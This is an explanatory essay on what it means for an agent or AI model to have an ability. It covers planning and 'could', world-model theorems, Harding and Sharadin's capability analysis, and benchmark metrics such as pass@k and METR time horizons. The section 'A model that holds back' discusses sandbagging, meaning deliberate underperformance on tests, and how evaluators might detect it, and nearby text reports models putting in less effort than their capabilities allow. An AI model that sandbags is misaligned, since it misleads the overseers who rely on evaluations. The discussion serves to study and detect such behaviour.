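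An agent may be able to recover if it notices that its plan is failing. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) distinguishes agents that repeat a failed tool call from agents that identify the kind of error and change their strategy. The right response depends on why the first attempt failed, since trying again makes sense for a stuck door but not for a locked one.

*The search may stop early.* The algorithms of Cimatti and colleagues are complete, so if they run to the end without finding a plan of the required kind, the model has none. If a search runs out of time, there may still be a plan it has not found. In the door example, if a search for a weak plan stops after one step, it has not reached *s0*.

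Sometimes we can prove, without a full search, that no plan exists. *Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of covering a board with dominoes. If we colour the cells so that every domino must cover one grey and one yellow cell, no arrangement of dominoes can cover a board with unequal numbers of grey and yellow cells.

*The evaluator may run the search instead of the agent.* Someone with a complete model of the safe can compute that entering 7304 opens it, but this doesn't help the person at the keypad unless they learn the result. Even an agent that is given a complete policy can follow it only if it is a uniform strategy, which prescribes the same action in situations the agent can't tell apart.

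It can also be unclear which part of a system is the agent. Upreti and colleagues distinguish implicit planning, in which a language model decides its own next steps, from explicit planning, in which the system writes down a multi-step plan, sometimes with help from a separate classical planner. If the situation includes the planner as a tool, the language model and the planner together may be able to reach a goal that the language model couldn't reach alone.

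*An agent may succeed without searching.* The clerk who enters the code by habit every morning needs no plan. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives a case in which even habit is unnecessary. Two states look the same to an agent, but it has to perform a different action in each to reach the goal. An agent without memory that always responds to the same observation with the same action never reaches the goal, but one that chooses at random reaches it with probability 1, without searching or knowing which state it is in.

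### "Could" as a label on reachable states

Yudkowsky's essay uses search to explain what people mean by "could". It starts with forward chaining, which works in the opposite direction from the algorithm above. A planner begins at the present state and labels each state it finds a way to reach as "reachable". If the goal gets the label, the planner has found a plan.

According to *Possibility and Could-ness*, the brain runs an instinctive planning algorithm of this general kind, which labels states as reachable, and that label feels from the inside like being able to get there. The algorithm labels actions as reachable automatically, because otherwise the search would have nowhere to start. It then extends the label to their consequences, so if someone can throw a rock, and throwing it would break a window, they can break the window.

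On this account, "I could reach X" is short for "I could reach X by taking action Y, if I wanted". A person who would never jump off a cliff can therefore truthfully say that they could. Their statement is compatible with determinism, even if it is physically impossible that they will choose to jump. To choose an action, an algorithm has to work out the consequences of several, although it will output only one. McCarthy and Hayes had made a similar point about deterministic programs.

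Yudkowsky separates this use of "could" from one that expresses probability. "I could have a heart attack at any time" does not mean that I could have one whenever I wanted. "The dart might hit the bull" and "she can hit the bull" differ in much the same way.

The essay treats reachability as transitive, so if you can drive from San Jose to San Francisco, and from there to Berkeley, you can drive from San Jose to Berkeley. Transitivity holds for weak, strong and strong cyclic plans, because the agent can carry out one plan and then the other. It does not hold in general if ability requires a minimum chance of success. Suppose the minimum is 0.85 and each leg succeeds independently with probability 0.9. The whole trip then succeeds with probability 0.81, so the agent is able to drive each leg but not the whole trip.

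The account does less well as a definition of ability. Suppose a bridge on the driver's route to Berkeley collapsed an hour ago and the driver has not heard. The driver's search has labelled Berkeley reachable, which explains why they think they can get there, but they can't get there by that route. Yudkowsky describes could-ness as what it feels like to have found a chain of actions that would lead to a state. When the model is wrong, an agent can have that feeling even though the chain it found would not lead to the state.

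The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised the problem of incomplete search in a comment on the essay. A person's algorithm may never consider most of the things they could do, such as jumping off a cliff in a clown suit. Aaronson suggested basing the account on an internal space of states instead of an algorithm. We could then say that a state is reachable if a complete search of the agent's own model would label it reachable. Jumping off the cliff in a clown suit would count as reachable. Opening the safe would not, if the search looks for guarantees, because the person's model does not show which code is right. But the search is then no longer essential to the account. Ability depends on whether the agent's information and available actions support a plan, which is close to Moore's definition of "can".

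Yudkowsky allows that "could" may always be relative to the agent who acts, in which case an evaluator's search need not give anyone else an ability. But people also use their own information when they talk about what others can do. For example, a bystander who knows where the prize is may say that Lizzie can win. An account of "could" that covers such remarks has to let it be relative to the speaker's model as well.

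The clerk who believes they have forgotten the code is the clearest counterexample to the claim that ability requires the label. They can open the safe, but their search does not label the open safe reachable. The account is more convincing as an explanation of deliberation, because it shows why an agent that chooses by comparing actions has to treat several of them as available, whatever the laws of physics allow it to choose.

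### Competence at many goals

The clerk has only one trick. An agent that can achieve many different goals might need more than habits, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem to this effect. They make these assumptions:

1. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of transitions do not change over time.
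2. The agent sees the full state, and its choices do not involve chance.
3. Goals consist of steps such as "reach this state next" or "reach this state eventually". The number of steps in a sequence is its depth, and a goal may allow several alternative sequences.
4. For every goal of depth at most *n*, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any policy could achieve.

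Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show how to compute an estimate *P̂* from the agent's choices alone, with this bound on the error:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.105 for goals of depth 51 and about 0.0105 for goals of depth 5,001. So we can recover a more accurate model from an agent's behaviour if the agent can handle deeper goals or if δ is smaller.

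The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose the door sticks again each time it closes, and the agent must push it ten times. We offer the agent two goals, "it opens at most *r* times" and "it opens more than *r* times", and its first action commits it to one of them. If each push works with probability 0.3, the door opens more than twice with probability 0.62, but more than three times with probability only 0.35. An optimal agent therefore bets on "more than *r*" when *r* is 2 and on "at most *r*" when *r* is 3. We can infer from this switch that the probability is roughly 0.3. An agent that is not quite optimal may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. Repeating the procedure for every transition gives a world model.

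The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, which pursue only the immediate result of their first action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the result it wants, but not how likely. It will pull the left lever rather than the right one whether their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, no procedure can recover non-trivial bounds on the transition probabilities from these agents' choices, even if the agents are optimal.

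They also tested a version of their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the fourth assumption. The recovered models still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learnt to handle deeper goals.

The theorem shows that a competent agent's policy contains information about its environment, but not that the agent uses this information to search. A huge table listing a good action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but an agent using it wouldn't plan when it acts. Richens and colleagues state that they prove neither that the agent uses the model in a specific way nor any deeper claim about what the agent knows. An agent with an accurate model can also plan badly, so a good model doesn't guarantee competence.

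The bound is also too loose to be informative about rare events. If *P* is 0.001, *n* is 51 and δ is 0.1, the bound on the error is about 0.0067, more than six times the probability itself. An agent could meet the conditions of the theorem without its policy reflecting that one push in a thousand breaks the door handle, even though this is the most important fact about the door for some ability claims.

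### Partial models and unlimited goals

Several papers from 2026 extend or qualify the theorem. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* extracts world models from an agent's Q-values, its estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, four training goals were enough to recover an accurate model. Agents that performed better tended to have more accurate models, and policies trained on those models did better on new goals.

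Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and agents that do not see the full state. The new version requires δ to be less than one half, because otherwise an agent that always tossed a fair coin between the two bets could meet the standard while revealing nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough for agents that do not choose at random.

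Surprisingly, the theorem still holds when the agent cannot see the full state, even if all states look the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the test goals concern the actual states rather than the agent's observations, so the agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has. The agent only has to calculate which bet is more likely to succeed. After placing that bet, it can move at random, because there is no time limit and it will eventually visit every state it needs. If the goals concerned observations instead, an agent that could see nothing useful might be optimal without knowing how its environment works.

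This makes the recovered model less like the map a planner uses to find a route. These particular tests require the agent to bet as if it knew the odds of each transition, but they don't require it to find a route.

Lu and colleagues question whether any realistic agent can be competent at every goal. They consider deterministic agents whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. They prove that if such an agent is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 it falls short of the required standard on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can add up over a long task, like the translator's rare mistakes in a long text.

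The theorem of Richens and colleagues still applies to goals of a fixed depth. They also argue that an agent that can handle deep enough goals must have a highly accurate model, even if its failure rate is high. But for the agents Lu and colleagues consider, this argument extends to unlimited depth only if the agent is optimal.

Lu and colleagues therefore test the agent's model one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that depend only on one transition, we can infer the probability of that transition from its choices, to within an error that shrinks roughly as 1/*n* when δ is small. In their experiments with goals of depth 100, this reduced the bound on the error from about 5.3 to 0.7 percentage points. The agent may model the route to the key and door accurately but not the rest of the maze.

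Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false world model in which the same policy would be competent. An observer who sees only the policy and assumes that the agent is competent could mistake this model for the real environment. To rule this out, their test compares the agent's choices with the true transition probability or a reliable estimate of it. The evaluator must therefore already know the part of the environment on which they test the agent.

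## What it means for an AI model to have a capability

Developers and regulators often claim that an AI model can pass a bar exam or write malware, usually based on a capability evaluation, a test meant to establish what an AI system can do. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) explain such claims by adapting the conditional analysis of human ability. On their account, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The difficulty is explaining what trying could be for software and how to test for it.

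They apply the idea to large language models, programs that continue a text one piece at a time. They study general abilities, such as adding two-digit numbers, rather than the specific ability to add one particular pair now.

### Where a model ends and its background conditions begin

The core of a language model is a mathematical function. Its input is a list of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its output is a score for every token that could come next. The function can answer a question only with a tokenizer, which cuts the text into tokens, and a sampling procedure, which uses the scores to choose the next token. Commercial products add hidden instructions, content filters and tools.

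Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function and count everything else, including the prompt, as background conditions. An evaluator starts with a query, such as the numbers 23 and 34, and uses a prompting strategy to turn it into a text, such as "What is 23 + 34?" Many texts can express the same query, and a model may answer only some of them correctly.

Harding and Sharadin admit that this boundary is largely a convention. They propose that a feature can count as part of the model to the extent that it stays the same in all evaluations. By this rule the tokenizer looks like part of the model, since developers train a model with one tokenizer and evaluators rarely change it. Harding and Sharadin leave it outside because some evaluators do change it, and in a 2023 experiment with abstract puzzles, changing it improved performance.

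Whether an ability claim is true can depend on what counts as part of the model. Language models have failed at questions about the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that a tokenizer may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", which leaves the model without direct access to the letters, and compares the failure to a limit of perception. If the tokenizer is part of the model, the model cannot count the letters in ordinary text, but if the tokenizer is a background condition, the same model may be able to count letters when each one arrives as a separate token.

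An AI agent is usually a model inside a harness, the software that runs it in a loop and connects it to tools. *When Agents Fail* (2026) varies models and harnesses separately but compares complete pairs, because each harness has its own loop and design choices. Comparing pairs suits claims about agents, since nobody deploys a model by itself. A claim about the model alone is still useful to someone who worries that another developer will build a better harness for it. Neither kind of claim is enough to establish what people can do with the model. For example, inexperienced programmers may be able to create malware using a model that cannot create it alone.

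### Three requirements

In the simplest evaluation, an evaluator asks a model one question under one set of conditions and concludes that the model has the ability if and only if it answers correctly. Harding and Sharadin explain what is wrong with this method through the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

Kevin might guess right about a single vase, so an ability requires reliability. An extreme case is UNIFORM, a program that picks every token at random. UNIFORM could produce any text that a language model writes, but almost no ability claim is true of UNIFORM. How reliable a model must be depends on the task. With hate speech, for example, evaluators may care whether the model ever produces any.

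Kevin might also fail because the light is poor, although he would succeed in daylight. The second requirement is therefore to separate *competence*, which is having the ability, from *performance*, which is showing it on an occasion. A language model may fail a question and then succeed when the prompt asks it to reason step by step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot answer a test in the required format but shows competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failure as an observation rather than a diagnosis, since the cause may be ambiguous wording or an error in extracting the answer.

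The third and final requirement is that success by *coincidence* should not count as evidence of ability. Kevin might get every vase right because he has seen them all before and memorised the labels, or because he sorts them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. In 2019, researchers found that BERT, an early language model, owed much of its high score on a test of logical inference to shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that reused the words of the premises. Its performance fell on examples where the shortcuts gave wrong answers. Harding and Sharadin add that if a shortcut worked on every vase, Kevin could detect forgeries by using it.

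It is often hard to tell which kind of success a model has had. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether impressive performance comes from human-like capacities or from shallow pattern matching.

### Why favourable conditions are not enough

According to Harding and Sharadin, people who work on machine learning mostly assume that a model can do a task if and only if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. In the table of actions and circumstances, each set of conditions is a row and each query is a column, so the assumption requires success in nearly every cell of at least one row. This resembles Brown's definition of ability, except that the evaluator chooses the row.

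The assumption meets the first two requirements, because it calls for reliability and a failure in one row does not rule out success in another. It does not exclude coincidence, because a prompting strategy can be any function from queries to texts. A strategy could compute each sum and include the answer in the prompt for the model to repeat, so a model that can only repeat text would count as able to add.

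Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition:

- A model can do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, the following holds reliably across queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, the model succeeds.

They call the "if" part "trying" for convenience, and propose a test for it. An output counts as an attempt if it changes when the evaluator changes something in the input that matters to the task, and stays the same when the evaluator changes something that doesn't.

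Suppose a model answers 57 to three prompts that each contain the question "What is 23 + 34?" The first contains only the question. The second begins with an order to output 57 whatever the question is, and the third begins with an order to output a random number between 50 and 60. The table shows what to expect from a model that adds in the first case and obeys the order in the other two.

| Prompt | Replace 23 with 24 | Replace "+" with "plus" | Attempt to add? |
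|---|---|---|---|
| the question alone | 58 | 57 | yes |
| order to output 57 | 57 | 57 | no |
| order to output a random number | any number in the range | any number in the range | no |

A model ordered to output 57 does not change its answer when it should, and a model ordered to output a random number may change its answer when it should not. Evaluators can also test the rival explanation, that the model is repeating a number, by replacing the 57 in the order with 61 and checking whether the model answers 61.

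A model can try to do something and fail. For example, a model that never carries would answer 53 to 27 + 36. It would still be trying to add, because its answer would change to 54 for 28 + 36 and stay 53 if the original question said "plus" instead of "+".

For this test, a relevant change to the input must alter the correct answer. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 doesn't count, because the sum stays the same. When the prompt supplies the answer, evaluators must change only the question, or the model will pass by repeating the new answer. Harding and Sharadin concede that for some tasks, including translation, any change to the input may be relevant. They also accept that no behavioural test can distinguish two capabilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, and suggest that evaluators may have to examine the model's internal workings.

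### The evaluation protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn the analysis into a procedure:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many queries. For addition, these could be pairs of two-digit numbers, with the correct sums as the standard of success.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Turn each query into an input and record the model's output.
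4. Apply a test for trying, fixed in advance, and discard every output that is not an attempt.
5. Conclude that the model can do the task if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries it attempts. Otherwise conclude that it cannot.

To test whether a model has an ability in a particular deployment, evaluators use the queries it will meet there and vary only what can vary there. If users of a web application control only the prompt, evaluators vary only the prompt. The result may differ from that of a general test. For example, an auctioneer who sells only vases that Kevin has memorised can rely on him to detect forgeries, although Kevin has no general ability to do so. Conversely, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to write hate speech but lacks the ability in that deployment.

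Success under one set of conditions can establish that a model has an ability, but failure under the conditions tested does not show that it would fail under all others. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which evaluators have done enough to elicit its best performance.

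### Forty attempts at two hundred questions

Suppose evaluators ask a model 200 questions. It genuinely attempts 40 of them and gets 38 right, and none of its other outputs is correct. It has succeeded on 95 per cent of its attempts and 19 per cent of the questions. Which of these two rates measures its capability?

Harding and Sharadin's analysis uses the 95 per cent, which is the model's success rate when it tries. They warn evaluators to be wary when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, and they recommend reporting how often it tries if the concern is what it will do in practice. Here the model tries on 20 per cent of queries, and multiplying that by 95 per cent gives the overall success rate of 19 per cent.

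If the 40 attempted questions were a random sample of the kind of question in the test, the success rate on attempts would probably lie between about 83 and 99 per cent. But they may not be typical, for example if the model attempts only sums without carrying. Had it attempted the other 160 questions too, it might have got all of them wrong or all of them right, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 19 to 99 per cent. The results therefore support a claim about the kind of question the model attempts, but not about its ability on the whole set. Someone who wants to use the model under these conditions should expect a score of 19 per cent, but that figure should not reassure anyone who fears that a better prompt will make the model attempt every question.

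Discarding outputs also affects comparisons. Suppose the model attempts all 200 questions under a second prompt and gets 180 right. Its success rate on attempts falls to 90 per cent, yet the second prompt gives much better evidence of a broad ability. Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing models under the conditions in which each is most successful. This is reasonable because models may need different prompts, but the rule needs a minimum number of attempts. If a model has a 50 per cent chance of getting each question right and attempts five questions under each of 50 prompts, it has about an 80 per cent chance of a perfect score under at least one prompt. Evaluators can guard against such chance results by testing the best prompt again on new questions.

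The test for trying can also hide fragile performance. If a model answers correctly when a question has a plus sign but wrongly when it has the word "plus", step 4 discards the correct answer as a non-attempt because an irrelevant change altered the output. Yet it would be natural to say that the model tried both times and has an unreliable method. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such variation as evidence about competence. It tests models on a family of ordering problems that grow more complex while requiring the same competence, and finds that changing the vocabulary alters which models rank highest. Evaluators who use the protocol should at least report why they discarded each output, so that readers can distinguish a refusal from an answer that changed when the question was reworded.

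### A model that never tries

If a model attempts none of the 200 questions, it never fails an attempt. On a purely logical reading of "if", the statement "if the model tries, it succeeds" is then true for every question. By the same reasoning, a program that only ever prints 57 can prove any theorem, because it never tries to. This absurdity doesn't arise on Jaster's account, on which the success rate is undefined, as with Betty in her coma, and the agent lacks the ability. It seems better for an evaluator to record that the test has not established whether the model has the ability.

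The problem arises in Harding and Sharadin's discussion of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards the kind of outputs people prefer. They argue that it mostly changes what a model tries to do and leaves intact what it would achieve if it tried. After such training a model produces less hate speech, but adversarial prompts or a little further training can bring it back. By contrast, prompting a model to reason step by step raises its chance of success when it tries.

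Suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could make the model try to produce hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think it would be natural to say that the training had removed the ability. Yet the conditional "if the model tried to produce hate speech, it would" may still be true. The red sweets example raised the same difficulty. Harding and Sharadin are not sure that the conditional has a definite truth value here, but they offer a remedy modelled on the act conditional analysis, which requires that some action be practically available to the agent. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the degree that the model is likely to produce a text that counts as performing it.

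The remedy gives the desired answer for the perfectly trained model, but it makes ability depend on how likely the model is to act. The distinction between competence and performance was meant to keep the two separate. The remedy also needs another threshold, since UNIFORM has a tiny chance of producing each text of a given length.

Harding and Sharadin treat a model that has been trained further as a new model, but they accept that if a small amount of training produces a capability, this is evidence that the original model already had it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it and absent if the model would need explicit training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a mathematical framework for distinguishing training that brings out an existing capability from training that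 teaches a new one.

### A model that holds back

A model may also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. The test for trying works well when a model refuses every question with the same sentence. Because that sentence stays the same when the numbers in the question change, evaluators discard it instead of counting it as a failure.

Wrong answers are harder to classify. Suppose a model works out each sum and then adds one. It answers 58 to "23 + 34", 59 to "24 + 34", and 58 again to "23 plus 34". It passes the test for trying to add, so evaluators will conclude that it tries and always fails. Harding and Sharadin's definition can avoid this conclusion because it relies on the best explanation of the output, and "it gives the sum plus one" fits better than "it tries to give the sum". But evaluators have to think of that explanation first,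 which would be harder if the model varied its errors.

Psychologists use another method to detect feigned memory loss, which is to look for scores well below chance. Someone who does not know the answers to 100 two-option questions should get about 50 right. The probability of getting 30 or fewer by guessing is about 1 in 25,000, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models prompted to underperform. The models favoured particular positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the correct answers. Harding and Sharadin's test might do better here, since choosing the same position regardless of the question is not an attempt to answer it.

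A model may also put more or less effort into a task. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, all now superseded, to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks. The models could take any number of noisy measurements of each block. In a separate task, they only had to estimate the height of one block. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. One wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once before moving on.

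Everitt and colleagues express effort as a fraction:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

The researchers use the separate small tasks to estimate what a model would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. If random towers average 15 cm, full use would give 17 cm and the model's actual towers average 16 cm, the fraction is one half. Most models fell short of 1 on some tasks. When the researchers told one of them to "really go for it", its performance improved, but not to the level its capabilities allowed. The estimate assumes that models make a fuller effort on the small tasks, so it would not detect a model that held back on those too. The results still show a limit of the protocol, which classes each output only as an attempt or not an attempt, so a careless attempt that fails counts against the ability as much as a careful one.

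### Is "trying" a fair notion for a model?

Harding and Sharadin do not claim that language models have the will or intention that people usually associate with trying, and they say their account does not depend on the word "trying". They judge an explanation of a model's output by how well it predicts what the model would do if the input were different. Similarly, one might explain a chess program's move by saying that it protects the queen.

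Some arguments support a richer notion. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers a theory on which someone desires a result if they generally do what would achieve it if their beliefs were true. A language model in an agent could meet that condition, and the paper finds that almost all the theories it examines support the conclusion that such a system could have beliefs and desires. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that we can use attitudes such as beliefs and desires to help explain an AI system's behaviour while avoiding many debates about AI minds. It also warns that principles of human psychology may not hold for AI systems. In people, trying hard and wanting to succeed usually go together, but evaluators cannot assume that they do in a model.

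*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) instead defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. It draws no conclusions about intent, because incompatible accounts of a model's internal workings can fit the same outputs. *The Master Key Hypothesis* also defines capability without reference to whether the model tries. It requires average performance across a range of queries and prompts to be well above a baseline, and to remain so when the queries and prompts change slightly. Ordering a model to output 57 therefore does not show that it can add, because 57 is the right sum for only 38 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. But a refusal lowers the average exactly as a wrong answer does, so the definition cannot distinguish a model that declines to add from one that adds badly.

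The best reason to keep a notion of trying is that it distinguishes a model that declines to add from one that adds badly. The first may succeed under a different prompt, but the second needs a better method. The notion is fair if it refers to a stated test of how outputs depend on inputs. It is misleading if readers infer that a model that passed the test wanted to succeed, or that one that failed was hiding something.

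### What later work has adopted

Later authors have mostly borrowed parts of the analysis. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites Harding and Sharadin's observation that evaluators often treat good performance as sufficient for competence and bad performance as proof that competence is absent.

In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) adopt all three requirements in their proposal for evaluating awareness, by which they mean the abilities to take in, store and use information to guide action. On their account, a system has an ability if it succeeds reliably, and not by coincidence, when it attempts relevant tasks. They therefore recommend testing a system on varied tasks and checking how well it copes with disturbances and new conditions. They also leave open what counts as the system, because tests of individual drones may miss what a swarm can do. Harding and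 Sharadin, by contrast, fix the boundary of the model before testing it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, use the analysis to organise descriptions of evaluations. Their framework has seven elements: the target, the task, the evaluated subject, the inputs, the criteria and evaluators, the measurement and the analysis of results. They take the requirement to identify the system, background conditions and the account of prompting strategies from Harding and Sharadin. They adapt the identification requirement to commercial practice by asking for a name and version, since developers often keep a model's architecture and parameters secret. They list settings, tools and computing budget as background conditions.

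They also repeat the definition of a capability as reliable success if the system "tried", but none of the seven elements is a record of whether it tried. An evaluator could complete all of them and report a score of 19 per cent without mentioning that the model attempted only 40 of the 200 questions.

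## What test results show about what an AI agent can and cannot do

A test score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), 38 language models answered problems from a graduate economics exam under four conditions. Each problem came with or without a red herring (irrelevant material that may mislead), and the prompt either asked for an explanation or did not. The table gives the average accuracy over 45,402 answers. Its last figure is derived from the overall average of 52.5 per cent.

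| | Original problem | Problem with a red herring |
|---|---|---|
| No request to explain | 55.2% | 43.6% |
| Request to explain | 62.2% | about 49% |

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy on the original problems by 7 percentage points. The effect of explaining may be larger, because the models explained 61 per cent of their answers without being asked. A red herring lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points. Accuracy on the original problems varied far more between models, from 27 per cent for the weakest to 83 per cent for the strongest, so these changes in wording matter most when evaluators compare models of similar strength.

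An agent's test results also depend on its tools and computing budget. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that OpenAI's o3, which set records in programming and mathematics at the end of 2024, benefited from a better harness and from more computation while answering. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, chooses these conditions. Its evaluators first try a model on a small set of development tasks, pick a suitable harness and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, within limits on tokens and time. Because the two sets are separate, a lucky result on a test task cannot influence the choice of harness. The procedure doesn't change the model, so it doesn't measure abilities that a little further training would bring out.

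### Once, on average or every time

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability 0.7 on each independent try. Three common scores describe this model very differently:

| Score | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | success on a single try | 70% |
| pass@8 | at least one success in eight tries | 1 − 0.3⁸, or 99.99% |
| pass^8 | success on all eight tries | 0.7⁸, or 5.8% |

Pass@8 counts a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds, while pass^8 requires all eight to succeed. The modal operators ◇ and □ differ in the same way, since ◇ requires a statement to be true in some accessible world and □ requires it to be true in every one. A report that a model "can do the task" could be based on either measure.

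The same average success rate on a benchmark can come from very different patterns of results, so it isn't enough to calculate pass@8 (the share of tasks with at least one success in eight tries) or pass^8 (the share with eight successes in eight tries). METR found that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using the older model GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each mixed task, its average is 50 per cent, its pass@8 is about two thirds, and its pass^8 is about one third. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would have the same average, but its pass@8 would be 99.6 per cent and its pass^8 would be 0.4 per cent.

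Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, built a benchmark to measure this difference on tasks that people find easy. It has 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. They tested 18 models, of which the best five had these results:

| What counts as success | Five best models |
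|---|---|
| a correct answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| at least one success over repeated tries | 100% |
| consistent success across repeated tries and variants | 86% on average, from 80.5% to 92.4% |

Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores for repeated tries ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The strict score is closer to general ability, because a model must cope with a range of similar situations to do well on it. It does not measure how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one of five models had answered wrong at least once in four tries.

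Models may fail because they lack the capability or because they don't use it consistently. The 100 per cent score suggests the latter, but guessing can also produce a success. For example, one question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and the answer is four. A model that could see only that the number was three, four or five, and picked one at random each time, would have about an 80 per cent chance of being right at least once in four tries.

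More computing power does not always help. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning produced far smaller gains on visual questions than on questions about text and symbols.

### Recognising a success

One success in many tries shows that success is possible, but the agent has the ability only if it can also tell which try succeeded. If a model writes eight proofs and one is correct, it has not yet given anyone a proof they can rely on. "Keep trying and stop when the answer is right" is a uniform strategy only for an agent that can tell right answers from wrong ones.

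For some tasks, it is easy to check whether an attempt succeeded. A safe opens when someone enters the right code, and a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. A model that can use the check and is allowed to retry can turn a low success rate on such tasks into a reliable ability. With a success rate of 1 per cent, 1,000 independent tries will almost certainly include a success.

A slightly unreliable check can make this method fail. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also accepts one wrong answer in ten, and the agent submits the first answer that passes. If 70 per cent of its tries are correct, the submitted answer is correct with probability 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 96 per cent. If only 1 per cent are correct, the probability is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9 per cent. The second agent usually submits a wrong answer, even though its 1,000 tries almost always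 include a correct one.

Retries must also be harmless. An agent that sends a payment to the wrong account has already failed, even if it would have got the account number right on the next try. The safe in the earlier example allows only three attempts.

An agent other than the model can recognise the success. Someone who uses a model to attack a computer system will notice when one of the model's programs lets them in, so pass@8 may be a good measure of what the attacker and the model can do together. Pass^8 is more relevant to a company that wants the model to handle its accounts unsupervised.

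### Time horizons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80 per cent of the time. Both horizons refer to the human expert's time, and the model itself is typically several times faster.

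To find the horizons, METR fits a curve to each model's results, on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The curve has two parameters: *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls. METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success probability *p* in a note on its modelling assumptions:

horizon(*p*) = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

If *p* is 0.5, the expression in brackets is 1, so the horizon is *h*. If *p* is 0.8, the expression is 1/4, so the horizon is shorter than *h*, and much shorter if β is small.

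*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest version of METR's tests, published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this version adds much longer tasks. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that the models still fall short of people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

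Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the horizons at both levels of success for the previous version, which METR introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). These models from early 2026 already have successors, but the contrast between the columns is instructive.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes |
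| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours |

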